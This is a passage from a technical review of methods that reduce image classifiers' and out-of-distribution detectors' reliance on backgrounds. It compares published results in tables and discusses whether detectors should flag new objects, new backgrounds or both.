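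This explanation concerns ImageNet accuracy. Later experiments suggest that a network trained with labels can come to rely less on backgrounds without becoming more accurate on ordinary photographs.

### Background mixup: masks from the encoder itself

Mo and colleagues create masks without a separate masking model by finding which parts of a photograph a contrastive encoder uses to distinguish it from others. Their method, ContraCAM, starts from the encoder's last feature grid, which records the strength of each feature at each position. For each feature, it computes how much increasing that feature would raise the score for distinguishing the photograph from a batch of others, averaged over the grid. This average is the feature's weight, or zero if the feature would lower the score. The mask is the weighted sum of the features at each position, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

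*Background mixup* then blends the photograph $x_1$ with a background $x_2^{\text{bg}}$ taken from another photograph:

$$\text{mask}(x_1)\cdot x_1 + (1-\text{mask}(x_1))\cdot x_2^{\text{bg}}$$

A pixel with a mask value of 0.7 keeps 70% of its own colour and takes 30% from the new background. This soft blend allows for uncertainty about where the object ends. Mo and colleagues first train an ordinary encoder to make the masks, then train a new one from scratch on views that may be blended. For MoCo-v2, each view has a 40% chance of being blended.

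They compared the soft blend with ordinary cutting and pasting, using a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet-9:

| MoCo-v2 training | Original | Mixed-Rand | BG-Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.2 | 60.3 | 20.6 |
| Soft blend, ContraCAM masks | 90.7 | 66.9 | 17.2 |
| Cut and paste, ContraCAM masks | 89.0 | 63.5 | 18.7 |
| Cut and paste, true masks | 89.7 | 72.0 | 12.5 |

Background mixup reduced the BG-Gap by 3.4 points, compared with 8.1 points with true masks. This difference can't be inferred from accuracy on the original photographs, which was a point lower with true masks. So poor masks may limit reductions in background reliance, even though Ryali and colleagues found that they do little harm to ImageNet accuracy.

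ContraCAM's masks also depend on the encoder whose bias they are meant to correct. They mark whatever distinguishes a photograph from the others in the batch. When Mo and colleagues compared a giraffe photograph only with other giraffe photographs, the mask covered the background. In a collection of bird photographs, the masks covered branches as well as birds.

### CLAD: a contrastive loss for a label-trained classifier

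*CLAD* (Wang, Machiraju and colleagues, 2022) adds a contrastive loss to the training of an ordinary classifier. To make the positive, it cuts out the object with GrabCut, which needs a box around the object, and pastes it onto a background from another class. The 32 negatives are other objects on backgrounds from the original object's class. For a dog on grass, the positive might be the same dog underwater, and a negative might be a fish pasted onto the background of another dog photograph.

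The program reuses earlier positives as negatives so that it doesn't have to make new ones for every image. It stores their representations in a separate queue for each background class, then draws the negatives for a dog image from the "dog background" queue. These negatives have the same kind of background as the dog image, whereas BG_Swaps copies the image's exact background.

Wang and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and continued training on ImageNet-9. Their variant CLAD+ also learns to classify the pasted pictures:

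| Training | Original | Mixed-Rand | Background only | BG-Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 96.0 | 73.4 | 42.9 | 14.1 |
| Only pictures with random backgrounds | 88.4 | 86.7 | 12.8 | 0.4 |
| CLAD | 95.9 | 87.5 | 31.3 | 2.6 |
| CLAD+ | 95.6 | 89.3 | 22.6 | 1.2 |

The second row is relevant to Ryali and colleagues' finding of no gain for label-trained networks. Changing backgrounds nearly eliminated this classifier's BG-Gap, although its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 7.6 points. Accuracy on ordinary photographs is evidently a poor measure of whether a background change has worked.

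CLAD's classifier still uses the background, despite its small gap. When scenery covered the object, it classified the image into the right group 31.3% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The background rarely outweighs a visible object, but it can still lead the classifier to a class when no familiar object is there, as happens when a detector is given a spurious OOD image.

The matched negatives helped less than the changed positives. When the negatives had backgrounds from random classes instead, CLAD's BG-Gap rose from 2.6 to 3.6 points, and CLAD+'s stayed at 1.2.

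### Automated Background Swapping: a few hundred labelled masks

CLAD needs a box around every object unless a separate tool supplies the masks. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, label only a small sample of images by hand. For Waterbirds, one person labelled 287 of the 4,795 training images in just over four hours by marking which squares of a 16-by-16 grid contained part of the bird. A small network trained on these labels then located the birds in the other images.

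The remaining steps are automatic. An image-completion network fills in the background where each bird was cut out. The program then rotates, resizes and moves each bird and pastes it onto a background from a randomly chosen class. An ordinary classifier is trained on the resulting images without a contrastive loss.

Background swapping works even if every object in the training data appears on its usual background. Roder and Schweighofer removed the 240 Waterbirds training images that show a bird on the "wrong" background. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was then 33.4% with standard training and 92.2% with background swapping. The method of Sagawa and colleagues reached only 27.6%, because the training data no longer contained the combinations it is meant to emphasise.

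Results on other datasets varied. On computer-generated pictures of four vehicle types in four settings, worst-group accuracy rose from 9.5% to 87.2%. On computer-generated pictures of dogs, it rose from 34.5% to 72.5% in one test but didn't improve in the easiest one, where standard training already reached 89.1%.

Whether the masks were too loose or too tight mattered more than how precise they were. Masks that were too tight lowered accuracy sharply, probably because they left pieces of the bird in the "background", while masks that included too much around the bird did little harm. The quality of the scenery painted into the hole mattered less, since filling the hole with the image's average colour instead lowered worst-group accuracy by only about two points.

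The four methods compare as follows. Their BG-Gaps come from encoders of different sizes with different training data, so only the change within each row is informative:

| Method | Main training signal | Source of the masks | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BG_Swaps | Contrastive, no labels | Network trained without labels | Both views' backgrounds, plus one matching negative | BG-Gap 11.1 → 3.8 |
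| Background mixup | Contrastive, no labels | The contrastive encoder | Views blended with other backgrounds | BG-Gap 20.6 → 17.2 |
| CLAD | Labels plus a contrastive loss | GrabCut and a box | Positive's background, plus 32 matching negatives | BG-Gap 14.1 → 2.6 |
| Automated Background Swapping | Labels | Network trained on a few hundred labelled images | Background of every training picture | Worst-group accuracy 33.4 → 92.2 |

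### Does detection improve too?

The main experiments with these four methods measure how well a network classifies known kinds of object or, in some tests by Ryali and colleagues and by Mo and colleagues, how well it locates them. They don't show whether the methods improve OOD detection. The "out-of-distribution" tests by Ryali and colleagues measure OOD generalisation, such as recognising an ImageNet object in a painting. Mo and colleagues mention OOD detection only as one use of contrastive learning.

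None of these papers compares a contrastive detector's AUROC before and after adding background changes, so they provide no direct evidence for the remedy that Guille-Escuret and colleagues proposed for CADet.

There is still good reason to try BG_Swaps on a detector, because its extra negative, a familiar background with the wrong contents, closely resembles a spurious OOD image. Training pushes the negative's representation away from that of the familiar object. CSI improved detection by treating rotated photographs as negatives in much the same way, but it is an open question whether this works as well with backgrounds.

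### BackMix: background changes and unknown classes

*BackMix*, by a different team (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2025), provides a direct test for label-trained networks. It studies *open-set recognition*, in which a system classifies images of known classes and rejects images of unknown ones. Rejecting unknown classes is the same task as OOD detection.

They began with photographs from COCO, which come with exact outlines of the objects. Twelve classes were known and six unknown, and the detection score was the classifier's confidence. AUROC in percent was:

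| Training pictures | Ordinary known and unknown photographs | Known objects on new backgrounds, ordinary unknown photographs | Ordinary known photographs, iNaturalist as unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 67.2 | 59.0 | 74.9 |
| Objects on plain grey | 52.7 | 53.0 | 50.9 |
| Objects on other photographs' backgrounds | 69.5 | 83.6 | 85.6 |

The largest gain, 24.6 points, is the hardest to interpret because the known images in that test are collages and the unknown ones are not. A network trained on collages might be more confident about anything that looks pasted. The other two tests avoid this problem by using only unaltered images. In those tests, random backgrounds raised AUROC by 2.3 points for unknown COCO classes and by 10.7 points for iNaturalist, the collection that also supplied the plant test set. Accuracy on the known classes fell from 80.1% to 76.4%.

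Networks trained only on grey backgrounds performed very badly, because their training images never showed an object in a real scene. BG_RM probably avoids this by greying the background in only some of the views.

Wang and colleagues then designed BackMix for datasets without outlines. For each training image, the program picks a second image from the batch and works as follows:

1. It estimates where the second image's object is, from the regions that most support the correct class in the classifier being trained.
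2. It blanks out the 25% of pixels that score highest.
3. It cuts a square half as wide and half as high as the picture from what remains, and pastes it onto the first image.
4. It trains the classifier on the result, with the first image's label.

BackMix keeps three quarters of the first image's area, including much of its background. Unlike the other methods, it therefore adds unrelated scenery without replacing the original scene.

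To explain why this should help, Wang and colleagues point out that many networks average their features over the whole picture. If the object covers a share $\lambda$ of it, the averaged features are $z_g = \lambda z_f + (1-\lambda) z_b$, where $z_f$ comes from the object and $z_b$ from the background. Suppose that the background is independent of both the object and the class $y$. Then

$$I(y; z_g) = I(y; z_f) - I(y; z_f \mid z_g)$$

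where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The last term is the information about the class that the average loses by mixing object and background. A network can reduce this loss to zero by giving backgrounds features of zero, or by storing object and background in separate entries. If it learns the first solution, an unknown object may also produce weak features, which a detector can recognise.

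A separate experiment supports this. Wang and colleagues attached an unrelated picture from another dataset below each CIFAR-10 training image and kept the CIFAR-10 label. With LSUN scenes as the unknown images, the AUROC of a score based only on the length of the feature vector rose from 66.5% to 98.9%.

BackMix improved all three detectors they combined it with. The table shows AUROC on two standard open-set tests, where ARPL and CSSR are existing methods designed for rejecting unknown classes:

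| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with BackMix | Tiny ImageNet | Tiny ImageNet with BackMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 67.7 | 91.3 | 57.7 | 80.4 |
| ARPL | 89.8 | 91.0 | 76.0 | 76.3 |
| CSSR | 90.7 | 94.2 | 80.6 | 83.1 |

The plain classifier gained 23.6 points on CIFAR-10 in large part because it started out weak, since the two stronger detectors gained 1.2 and 3.5 points. We also can't attribute the whole gain to backgrounds from these tests. BackMix pastes its squares at random, so they sometimes hide part of the object and force the classifier to recognise it from the rest. The COCO experiment is better evidence about backgrounds because Wang and colleagues used exact outlines and left the objects intact.

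## What other methods make detection depend less on the background?

Background swapping and BackMix add new backgrounds to familiar images. Other methods keep the background and change the object, the representation or the detection score. Some need only familiar images and a pretrained network. Others also need labels for each image's setting or, like SPROD, for the familiar classes.

### Distorting the object and keeping the scene

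Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025), in *A Contrastive Teacher-Student Framework for Novelty Detection Under Style Shifts*, make artificial OOD images by damaging the object in a familiar photograph. Their method uses no labels for the familiar images, but it starts from a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet. It has five steps:

1. The program maps which parts of a photograph most affect the pretrained network's output. It does the same for a lightly altered copy, with different colours for example, and multiplies the two maps. Regions that matter in both copies probably belong to the object.
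2. It picks the region with the highest total, covering 20% to 50% of the picture, applies two strong distortions such as rotation or elastic warping, and pastes the result back. The rest of the scene stays as it was.
3. A *teacher* network learns to tell the originals from the distorted copies. Only its last layer changes during training.
4. A *student* network learns from a contrastive loss. The loss pulls the student's output for a view of a familiar photograph towards the teacher's outputs for both views of that photograph. It pushes the output away from those for other photographs and for distorted copies.
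5. The detection score is the disagreement between teacher and student, which should be larger for OOD images.

Like the extra negative in BG_Swaps, a distorted copy keeps the original image's scene, so a student that represented only the scene could not distinguish the copy from the original.

For the Waterbirds test, Mirzaei and colleagues trained on 3,420 landbirds on land and 180 on water, and treated waterbirds as OOD. They tested once with every bird on land and once with every bird on water. For the driving test, they trained on photographs of streets without pedestrians, cyclists or other obstacles, and treated streets with them as OOD. They then repeated the test on scenes from the video game Grand Theft Auto V.

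The table compares their method with two earlier contrastive detectors, CSI and MSAD, and with two other detectors that use pretrained networks. MSAD adapts a pretrained network with a contrastive loss, while CSI trains from scratch. AUROC in percent was:

| Detector | Birds on land | Birds on water | Street photographs | Game scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | 66.8 | 62.3 | 68.9 | 55.6 |
| MSAD | 69.2 | 60.4 | 86.5 | 67.4 |
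| UniAD | 77.1 | 75.0 | 92.0 | 59.7 |
| Transformaly | 81.0 | 79.3 | 87.4 | 70.5 |
| Teacher-student method | 76.5 | 74.0 | 92.9 | 84.2 |

The new method beat both contrastive detectors on all four tests. It beat every other detector by a large margin on the game scenes, but those scenes differ from street photographs in lighting, texture and much else besides the background. On Waterbirds, where only the background changes, Transformaly and UniAD did better. Replacing the ResNet-18 with a vision transformer raised the new method's AUROC on water to 77.8%, still below Transformaly's.

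CSI scores 66.8% when the OOD images show an unfamiliar kind of bird on the usual land background. This is close to the missing test of a SimCLR-type encoder on new objects in familiar scenes. But the two kinds of bird also look alike, and neither Waterbirds test mixes backgrounds, so relying on the background doesn't necessarily lower AUROC. A harder test would compare waterbirds on land with landbirds on water.

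It is also unclear whether the improvement comes from keeping the scene intact. AUROC for birds on water was only 56.7% without artificial OOD images and with an ordinary teacher-student loss. It was 74.2% when Mirzaei and colleagues distorted the whole picture instead of just the object, about the same as the full method's 74.0%. Distorting only the object did better than distorting the whole picture for birds on land, by 4 points, and for brain scans from a different source, by almost 9.

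Including a few training images from the second setting can greatly improve detection. When the share of game scenes in the driving data rose from 5% to 20%, AUROC on those scenes rose from 79.8% to 89.3% for the new method and from 59.1% to 75.1% for MSAD.

### Comparing only images from the same setting

If someone has labelled the setting of each training image, contrastive training can use the labels to remove that information from the representation. Cohen, Kahana and Hoshen (2022), in *Red PANDA*, do this by comparing each image only with others that have the same label. A mallard on water would have other birds on water as negatives, but no birds on land. The contrastive part of the loss is

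$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = \log \sum_{n_i = n_j} e^{\mathrm{sim}(f(x_i),\, f(x_j))}$$

where $f$ is the encoder, $n_i$ is the label of image $x_i$, and the sum covers only pairs of images with the same label. Lowering the loss pushes the images in each group apart. This is a deliberate version of the matching negatives that large batches supply only by luck, and it removes the benefit of recording the water.

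The loss also tends to spread each group evenly over the same sphere, so the representations of water photographs and land photographs cover the same region. Two other terms keep useful information in the representation. One pulls together the representations of altered copies of the same image. The other trains a second network to rebuild the image from its representation and its setting label. Because that network receives the label separately, the representation doesn't need to contain it. An image's detection score is its similarity to the nearest training image.

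Cohen and colleagues tested whether the detector could ignore camera angle in pictures of cars and of small figures, and whether it could ignore the difference between photographs and sketches of shoes. They removed some combinations from the training data, such as one car model seen from one angle. The most demanding measure compares new objects with familiar objects in these unseen combinations, much like comparing the boat on the pond with the mallard on the street. AUROC on this measure, in percent, was:

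| Detector | Cars | Small figures | Shoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR loss, nearest neighbour | 74.1 | 63.8 | 51.0 |
| CSI | 53.8 | 57.5 | 41.2 |
| Pretrained ImageNet encoder, nearest neighbour | 91.6 | 76.8 | 45.5 |
| Red PANDA | 98.0 | 94.3 | 71.9 |

On the shoes, CSI did worse than guessing. It tended to rate sketches of boots and photographs of sandals, both familiar types of shoe, as more unusual than slippers, which were new. The first row is the most informative comparison because Cohen and colleagues replaced the separate losses for each group with a single contrastive loss there. With that loss, the labels improved detection by 21 to 31 points. This is good evidence that a contrastive detector can learn to ignore a named attribute, although none of the experiments used the background as that attribute.

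The Waterbirds comparison by Mirzaei and colleagues includes Red PANDA with background labels. Its AUROC was 76.8% on land and 72.4% on water, 10 points above CSI in both tests. Some of this lead may come from pretraining, which CSI lacks. But MSAD also starts from a pretrained network, and Red PANDA beat it by 12 points on water.

### Removing the entries that change with the setting

Setting labels can also improve a detector without any retraining. Stylist, the method of Smeu, Burceanu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Novelty Detection through Style-Conscious Feature Ranking*, keeps the encoder fixed and deletes some entries of its representation. It gives each entry $i$ the score

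$$\text{score}_i = \mathbb{E}_{a \neq b}\left[W\big(p(f_i \mid a),\ p(f_i \mid b)\big)\right]$$

Here $p(f_i \mid a)$ is the distribution of the entry's values over training images from setting $a$, and the average covers all pairs of settings. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values in one distribution must move, on average, to match the other. If an entry averages 0.2 in forests and 0.8 on mountains, with the same spread in both, the distance is 0.6. Stylist removes the entries with the highest scores and runs an ordinary detector on the rest.

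This assumes that the objects are distributed similarly across settings. If nearly all the forest photographs showed woodpeckers and nearly all the lake photographs showed ducks, an entry for beak shape could also score highly.

To test Stylist, Smeu and colleagues made COCOShift by pasting objects from COCO into landscapes from Places. They treated food as familiar and electronic devices and kitchenware as OOD. The training images used five kinds of landscape, such as forests and mountains, and the main test used four others, such as lakes and gardens. Waterbirds was unsuitable because it has only two kinds of background, and Stylist needs at least two for training, which would leave no new ones for testing.

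In the most strongly correlated version, farms and mountains each had about 1,400 training images of food, while the other three landscapes had about 70 each. AUROC in percent was:

| Encoder and score | All entries | After Stylist | Entries kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, nearest neighbours | 79.8 | 85.1 | 30% |
| ResNet-18, nearest neighbours, lengths scaled to 1 | 86.2 | 86.2 | 100% |
| ResNet-18 fine-tuned with a labelled contrastive loss, nearest neighbours | 82.3 | 82.3 | 100% |
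| CLIP, nearest neighbours | 94.5 | 94.9 | 95% |

Stylist improved the plain nearest-neighbour score by 5.3 points, but scaling each representation to length 1 did slightly better and needed no labels for the setting. Once the representations had the same length, removing entries brought no further gain. Removing entries also brought no gain for the encoder fine-tuned with a contrastive loss, and only 0.4 points for CLIP.

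CLIP had little room to improve, partly because Smeu and colleagues kept a picture in the dataset only if CLIP correctly identified the pasted object. This removed pictures with unclear objects, but also pictures in which the landscape had misled CLIP.

Even the strongest correlation between food and landscape lowered the AUROC of the plain ResNet-18 score by only 1.1 points, from 80.9% when food was spread evenly over the five landscapes. Stylist also raised the AUROC in the evenly spread case, to 83.5%, so it may help mostly by removing variation between landscapes, whether or not the landscape is correlated with the object.

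The ranking identifies entries that describe the setting. When Smeu and colleagues encoded the object and the landscape separately and joined the two lists, the top 40% of the ranking came entirely from the landscape list. In an ordinary representation, a classifier could name the landscape with high accuracy from the top 5% alone. But one entry in such a representation can describe both the object and the landscape, so deleting it may remove information about the object too.

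The gains were smaller on two datasets without pasted objects. Nearest-neighbour AUROC rose from 59.0% to 60.3% on satellite photographs from a new continent. It rose from 50.6% to 50.8% on sketches and quick drawings when the training images were mostly photographs, paintings and clip art.

### Scoring the object and the background separately

With class labels, a detector can learn what both familiar objects and familiar backgrounds look like. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Disentangled Foreground and Background Features* (Ding and Pang, 2024) uses the background as extra evidence instead of trying to ignore it.

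They start with a label-trained classifier and map how strongly each part of a training image supports the correct class. Parts below half of the maximum become background. A second network then learns to assign every pixel either to one of the $K$ familiar classes or to an extra class for background. Averaging its features over the picture turns it into an image classifier with $K+1$ outputs, without further training. For a score $S_h$ based on the raw object outputs, such as the energy score, the combined score is

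$$S(x) = S_h(x) + \frac{S_b(x)}{T}$$

where $S_b$ is the output for the background class and $T$, set to 2.5, controls its influence. The table shows FPR95 in percent for the energy score, for the background output alone, and for both together:

| Familiar images | OOD images | Energy | Background | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 19.7 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 42.0 | 38.2 | 19.9 |
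| CIFAR-100 | Scenes | 74.8 | 26.6 | 48.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 64.3 | 89.2 | 54.0 |

The background output worked very well when the OOD images had little in common with the familiar backgrounds. It nearly failed when CIFAR-100 was familiar and CIFAR-10 was OOD, which Ding and Pang attribute to the two datasets' similar backgrounds. Even then, combining the background score with a weaker object score lowered FPR95 by 10 points, but combining it with ViM, a stronger one, raised FPR95 slightly, from 59.1% to 60.9%.

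The best value of $T$ also depends on the OOD images. A larger value reduces the background's influence, which improved detection of CIFAR-10 images but worsened detection of scenes. None of the test pairs kept the background fixed while changing the object, so the improvement doesn't show that the detector would reject a new object against a familiar background.

### Subtracting the effect of the background

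*Projection Regret* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2023) needs no labels or separate encoder. It uses a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise from familiar pictures. The method adds a moderate amount of noise to a test image, and the model then removes it. A model trained on churches might turn a photograph of a bridge into a church with much the same sky and surroundings. A large difference between this new picture, called the *projection*, and the original suggests that the object was unfamiliar.

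The background changes a little too, and it may cover far more of the picture than the object. To correct for this, the program projects the projection again and subtracts the second change from the first:

$$S(x) = d\big(x, \Pi_\beta(x)\big) - \mathbb{E}\left[d\big(x', \Pi_\beta(x')\big)\right], \qquad x' = \Pi_\alpha(x)$$

$\Pi$ is a projection, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the amounts of noise, and $d$ uses a neural network to measure how different two pictures are. The average is over random noise. The first projection $x'$ should already show a familiar object, so the change from projecting it again should come mostly from the background. A high score means OOD.

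Suppose that projecting a calm pond changes a picture by 0.10, projecting a dense reed bed changes it by 0.30, and turning a boat into a bird adds 0.15. The first distance is then 0.25 for a boat on the pond and 0.30 for a mallard in the reeds, so the mallard looks more unusual. Subtracting the background changes leaves 0.15 for the boat and 0 for the mallard.

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as OOD, the correction gave an AUROC of 77.5%, compared with 62.0% for an earlier method using the same kind of generator. It barely helped with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as OOD, where AUROC was 57.7% compared with 57.3%. This suggests that similar backgrounds are not the only obstacle. A generator trained on 100 varied classes may be able to reproduce many of the CIFAR-10 objects, leaving little difference to detect.

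Projection Regret was also weaker than the best contrastive detectors, since CSI had reached 89.2% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. It was tested only on 32-by-32-pixel images, and these dataset pairs do not control for the background. The method also depends on the amount of noise, because too little leaves the object unchanged and too much produces an entirely new picture. Choi and colleagues first looked for settings that detected rotated familiar images, then added up the scores from several settings near the best one.

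### Checking an object part by part

*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents CoOD, a detector that looks for the parts a familiar object should have. It uses CLIP without further training. For each familiar class, a language model lists a few visible parts, such as the beak, head, wings and tail of a robin. CoOD then combines two scores.

For the first, the program estimates where each part is, zooms in on the object and blurs everything outside the part. CLIP then compares the resulting image with the part's name. The score is the probability of the class multiplied by the average match of its parts.

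The second score measures how the parts of the image fit together. The program matches small patches of the test image to patches in a sample of familiar images, then checks how well their positions line up after shifting, scaling or slanting the picture. This can detect a cup with its handle on the inside, where every part is familiar but the arrangement is wrong.

Liu and colleagues also tested a fast version that compares the whole image with the names of the parts, without locating or blurring anything. The table shows FPR95 in percent. In the ImageNet test, the OOD images were plants, textures and two sets of scenes. In the bird test, some species were familiar and others were OOD.

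| What CLIP compares | ImageNet | Bird species | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image with class names | 37.6 | 73.0 | 89 |
| Whole image with class and part names | 17.9 | 31.7 | 85 |
| Full CoOD | 18.6 | 22.7 | 1.5 |

Most of the improvement came from adding part names. On ImageNet, the fast version had a slightly lower FPR95 than the full one, so separating the object from its background can't explain the gain there. On the bird species, the full version's acceptance rate for OOD images was 9 points lower, but it was almost 60 times slower than CLIP with class names.

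An experiment on 54 ImageNet classes tested blurring more directly. With the first score alone, blurring everything outside each part lowered FPR95 from 19.8% to 16.1%, and zooming in lowered it further to 14.3%. Blurring also removes other parts of the object, so some of this gain may not come from removing the background.

CoOD also did better than class names alone when the familiar objects came from ObjectNet, which has unusual backgrounds and viewpoints. On 104 classes, it lowered FPR95 from 40.0% to 23.9%. A much simpler score, the highest similarity to any class name before conversion to a probability, gave an FPR95 nearly as low, at 26.0%.

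### Wrong object maps and missing labels

The methods fail for different reasons, as the table shows. No paper applied its method to an encoder trained only on views of unlabelled photographs, as SimCLR's is.

| Method | Needs besides familiar images | Contrastive training in the tests | Main cost | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-student | Pretrained network | Student only | Training a student | The distortion misses the object or looks unlike real OOD images |
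| Red PANDA | Setting labels, pretrained network | Yes, after pretraining | Training an encoder and an image generator | Different settings contain different objects |
| Stylist | Setting labels, pretrained encoder | CLIP and a labelled variant | Ranking the entries | One entry describes both object and setting |
| Ding and Pang | Class labels, pretrained network | No | Training a pixel classifier | OOD images have familiar backgrounds |
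| Projection Regret | Nothing more | No | Training a diffusion model | Too much or too little noise |
| CoOD | Class names, CLIP, a language model | CLIP | Slow scoring | The list of parts includes scenery |

If the teacher-student method distorts the forest instead of the landbird, it trains on an intact landbird as an OOD example. When Mirzaei and colleagues distorted random regions, AUROC for birds on water fell from 74.0% to 64.5%, or to 65.8% with larger regions covering 40% to 70% of the picture. Mirzaei and colleagues also warn that textures often have no clear object to distort.

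As with ContraCAM, a biased network can produce a biased map. Ding and Pang show an ordinary classifier that uses the rider to recognise a horse, and a map based on that classifier could mark the rider as part of the object. They found that a different mapping technique changed average AUROC by only 0.3 points, but both techniques based their maps on a classifier, so they may share errors.

CoOD can make a similar mistake because a language model lists the parts it looks for. The list for a drilling platform includes "sea", so an image of empty water could match one of the expected parts. When Liu and colleagues prompted the language model to add at least one rare or spurious part to every class, FPR95 rose by only 0.6 points on the 54 ImageNet classes. That average doesn't show how CoOD handles OOD images that contain the spurious part.

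Labels for the setting are sometimes easy to obtain. CLIP separated photographs of shoes from sketches with 99.97% accuracy, which would be accurate enough for Red PANDA. The backgrounds of ordinary photographs are harder to label, because someone first has to decide which differences matter. With a single label for water, an encoder could still record the details of each pond, as it can with large pools of negatives.

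Even with perfect labels, Red PANDA needs similar objects in each setting. If every waterbird is on water and every landbird on land, spreading both groups over the same sphere could make their representations overlap. Cohen and colleagues expect much worse results when the settings have few objects in common.

The setting labels that Stylist uses may be partly replaceable. Smeu and colleagues also ranked the entries by how much each contributed to the main directions of variation, which requires no labels. On COCOShift, removing entries in that order gave an AUROC of 83.7% at the strongest correlation, compared with 85.1% for Stylist. At a weaker correlation both methods reached 84.7%, and with no correlation the label-free ranking scored 1.1 points higher.

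## Should a detector ignore the background?

A detector that ignores backgrounds can reject a boat on a familiar pond, but it can't detect that a familiar mallard is standing in a desert. In the earlier example, where the background has weight $w$ in the representation, moving the mallard from a pond to an unfamiliar scene lowers its score by $0.9w$. The mallard in the unfamiliar scene still scores $0.9(1-2w)$ higher than the boat on the pond. Lowering $w$ from 0.5 to 0 widens this gap between the mallard and the boat from 0 to 0.9, but it shrinks the drop in the mallard's score from 0.45 to 0.

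Guille-Escuret and colleagues acknowledge this drawback when they propose altering backgrounds in CADet's training. They accept it because they think background shifts are generally less relevant to deployed systems.

### Three definitions and four images

Whether the cost matters depends on what the detector should flag. Three definitions of OOD give different answers for the same four images:

| Image | Score | OOD = new object | OOD = new background | OOD = either |
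|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mallard on a pond | $0.9$ | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Mallard in a desert | $0.9(1-w)$ | Accept | Flag | Flag |
| Boat on a pond | $0.9w$ | Flag | Accept | Flag |
| Camel in a desert | $0$ | Flag | Flag | Flag |

The best weight depends on the definition. The gap between accepted and flagged images is widest at $w=0$ for new objects and at $w=1$ for new backgrounds, and it is 0.9 in both cases. For the third definition, which covers both kinds of change, the widest gap is only 0.45. It occurs at $w=0.5$, where the mallard in the desert and the boat both score 0.45. Using a single score to detect both kinds of change therefore separates each less clearly from the accepted images.

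### The case for flagging only new objects

Ahmed and Courville argue in *Detecting semantic anomalies* that OOD detection makes sense only for a specified task. A kitchen with a bed in the middle is unusual for a scene classifier, but an object classifier should still recognise the bed. In their view, wanting an object classifier to be less certain in new surroundings means wanting a biased one. *COOkeD* (2025) likewise counts familiar classes under new conditions as ID, because the classifier should be able to label them.

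Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, turned this position into a test. They trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and used notMNIST, a set of letters, as OOD images. The usual test counts only MNIST digits as familiar. The *full-spectrum* test also counts digits from two other collections, including the house numbers of SVHN. AUROC in percent was:

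| Score | Only MNIST digits familiar | Other digits familiar too |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 88.8 | 32.5 |
| Energy | 99.7 | 25.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 88.4 | 79.1 |
| SEM | 99.5 | 96.7 |

The energy score went from nearly perfect to far worse than guessing because it ranked many of the new digits as more unusual than the letters. In the usual test, even a score based only on image style, such as contrast, reached 99.8%, so a detector can do very well on that test without recognising any digits.

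SEM is the score that Yang, Zhou and Liu designed for the harder test. It is

$$\mathrm{SEM}(x) = \log p(x) - \log p(x_n)$$

where $p(x)$ is the estimated probability of the network's last-layer features and $p(x_n)$ that of simple style statistics from its first layer. The subtraction is meant to cancel the style and leave the content. It assumes that the two are independent, which is not true of birds and water.

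### The case for flagging new backgrounds

Some research on text treats the background as the thing to detect. For a program that judges whether film reviews are favourable, the sentiment plays the role of the object, and the subject and style of the text play the role of the background. A review of a kettle has a sentiment too, but the program may misjudge it. Duan, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *BARLE*, argue that such shifts are more common in practice than new classes. Their method has three steps:

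1. A language model rewrites each training text. It masks words at random and picks each replacement from the 100 words it rates most likely. In one example, "a sane and breathtakingly creative film" became "a massive and perfectly executed painting", which is still praise but no longer about a film.
2. The classifier learns from its labels and from two contrastive losses. One pushes original texts away from rewritten ones, and the other groups the originals by label.
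3. An existing score, such as Mahalanobis distance, measures how unusual a new text's representation is.

BG_Swaps does the reverse with photographs, pulling together views that share an object but differ in background.

With Mahalanobis distance as the score, AUROC in percent was:

| Familiar texts | OOD texts | Ordinary training | BARLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers from Yahoo | News articles | 88.8 | 96.0 |
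| Amazon product reviews | Film reviews | 53.7 | 80.3 |
| Book reviews | DVD reviews | 57.1 | 66.5 |

In the Yahoo test, the two contrastive losses raised AUROC, averaged over four scores, from 78.0% to 85.4%, while accuracy on familiar texts barely changed, from 82.9% to 83.0%. An encoder can evidently record the background and still support a good classifier, at least when it also learns from labels. The conflict between the two goals may therefore come more from the single detection score than from the encoder. Duan and colleagues did not test whether BARLE can also detect new classes.

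New classes and background shifts may call for different detection scores. Arora, Huang and He (2021) found in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* that a classifier's confidence detected new classes better than an estimate of how probable the text was. Duan and colleagues saw larger gains on background shifts from scores based on distances between representations than from scores based on the classifier's outputs.

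### A car in an unfamiliar landscape

The view that background shifts matter little is hard to defend for driving. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, explain that engineers argue for a system's safety only under stated conditions, called its *operational design domain*. The safety guarantees may not hold outside those conditions, and OOD detection is meant to detect when the system has left them. The paper's examples of shifts include using a vision model at night after training it on daytime images, and more fog or rain than the designers expected.

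Suppose a car's safety argument covers wooded roads, but the car enters a desert. A pedestrian there is a known object in a new scene. A detector that ignores backgrounds accepts the image, which is correct if it is only meant to catch unknown objects. But the car has left the conditions in which it was shown to be safe, and this detector can't register the change. The car could use a map to identify the desert, but not sudden fog.

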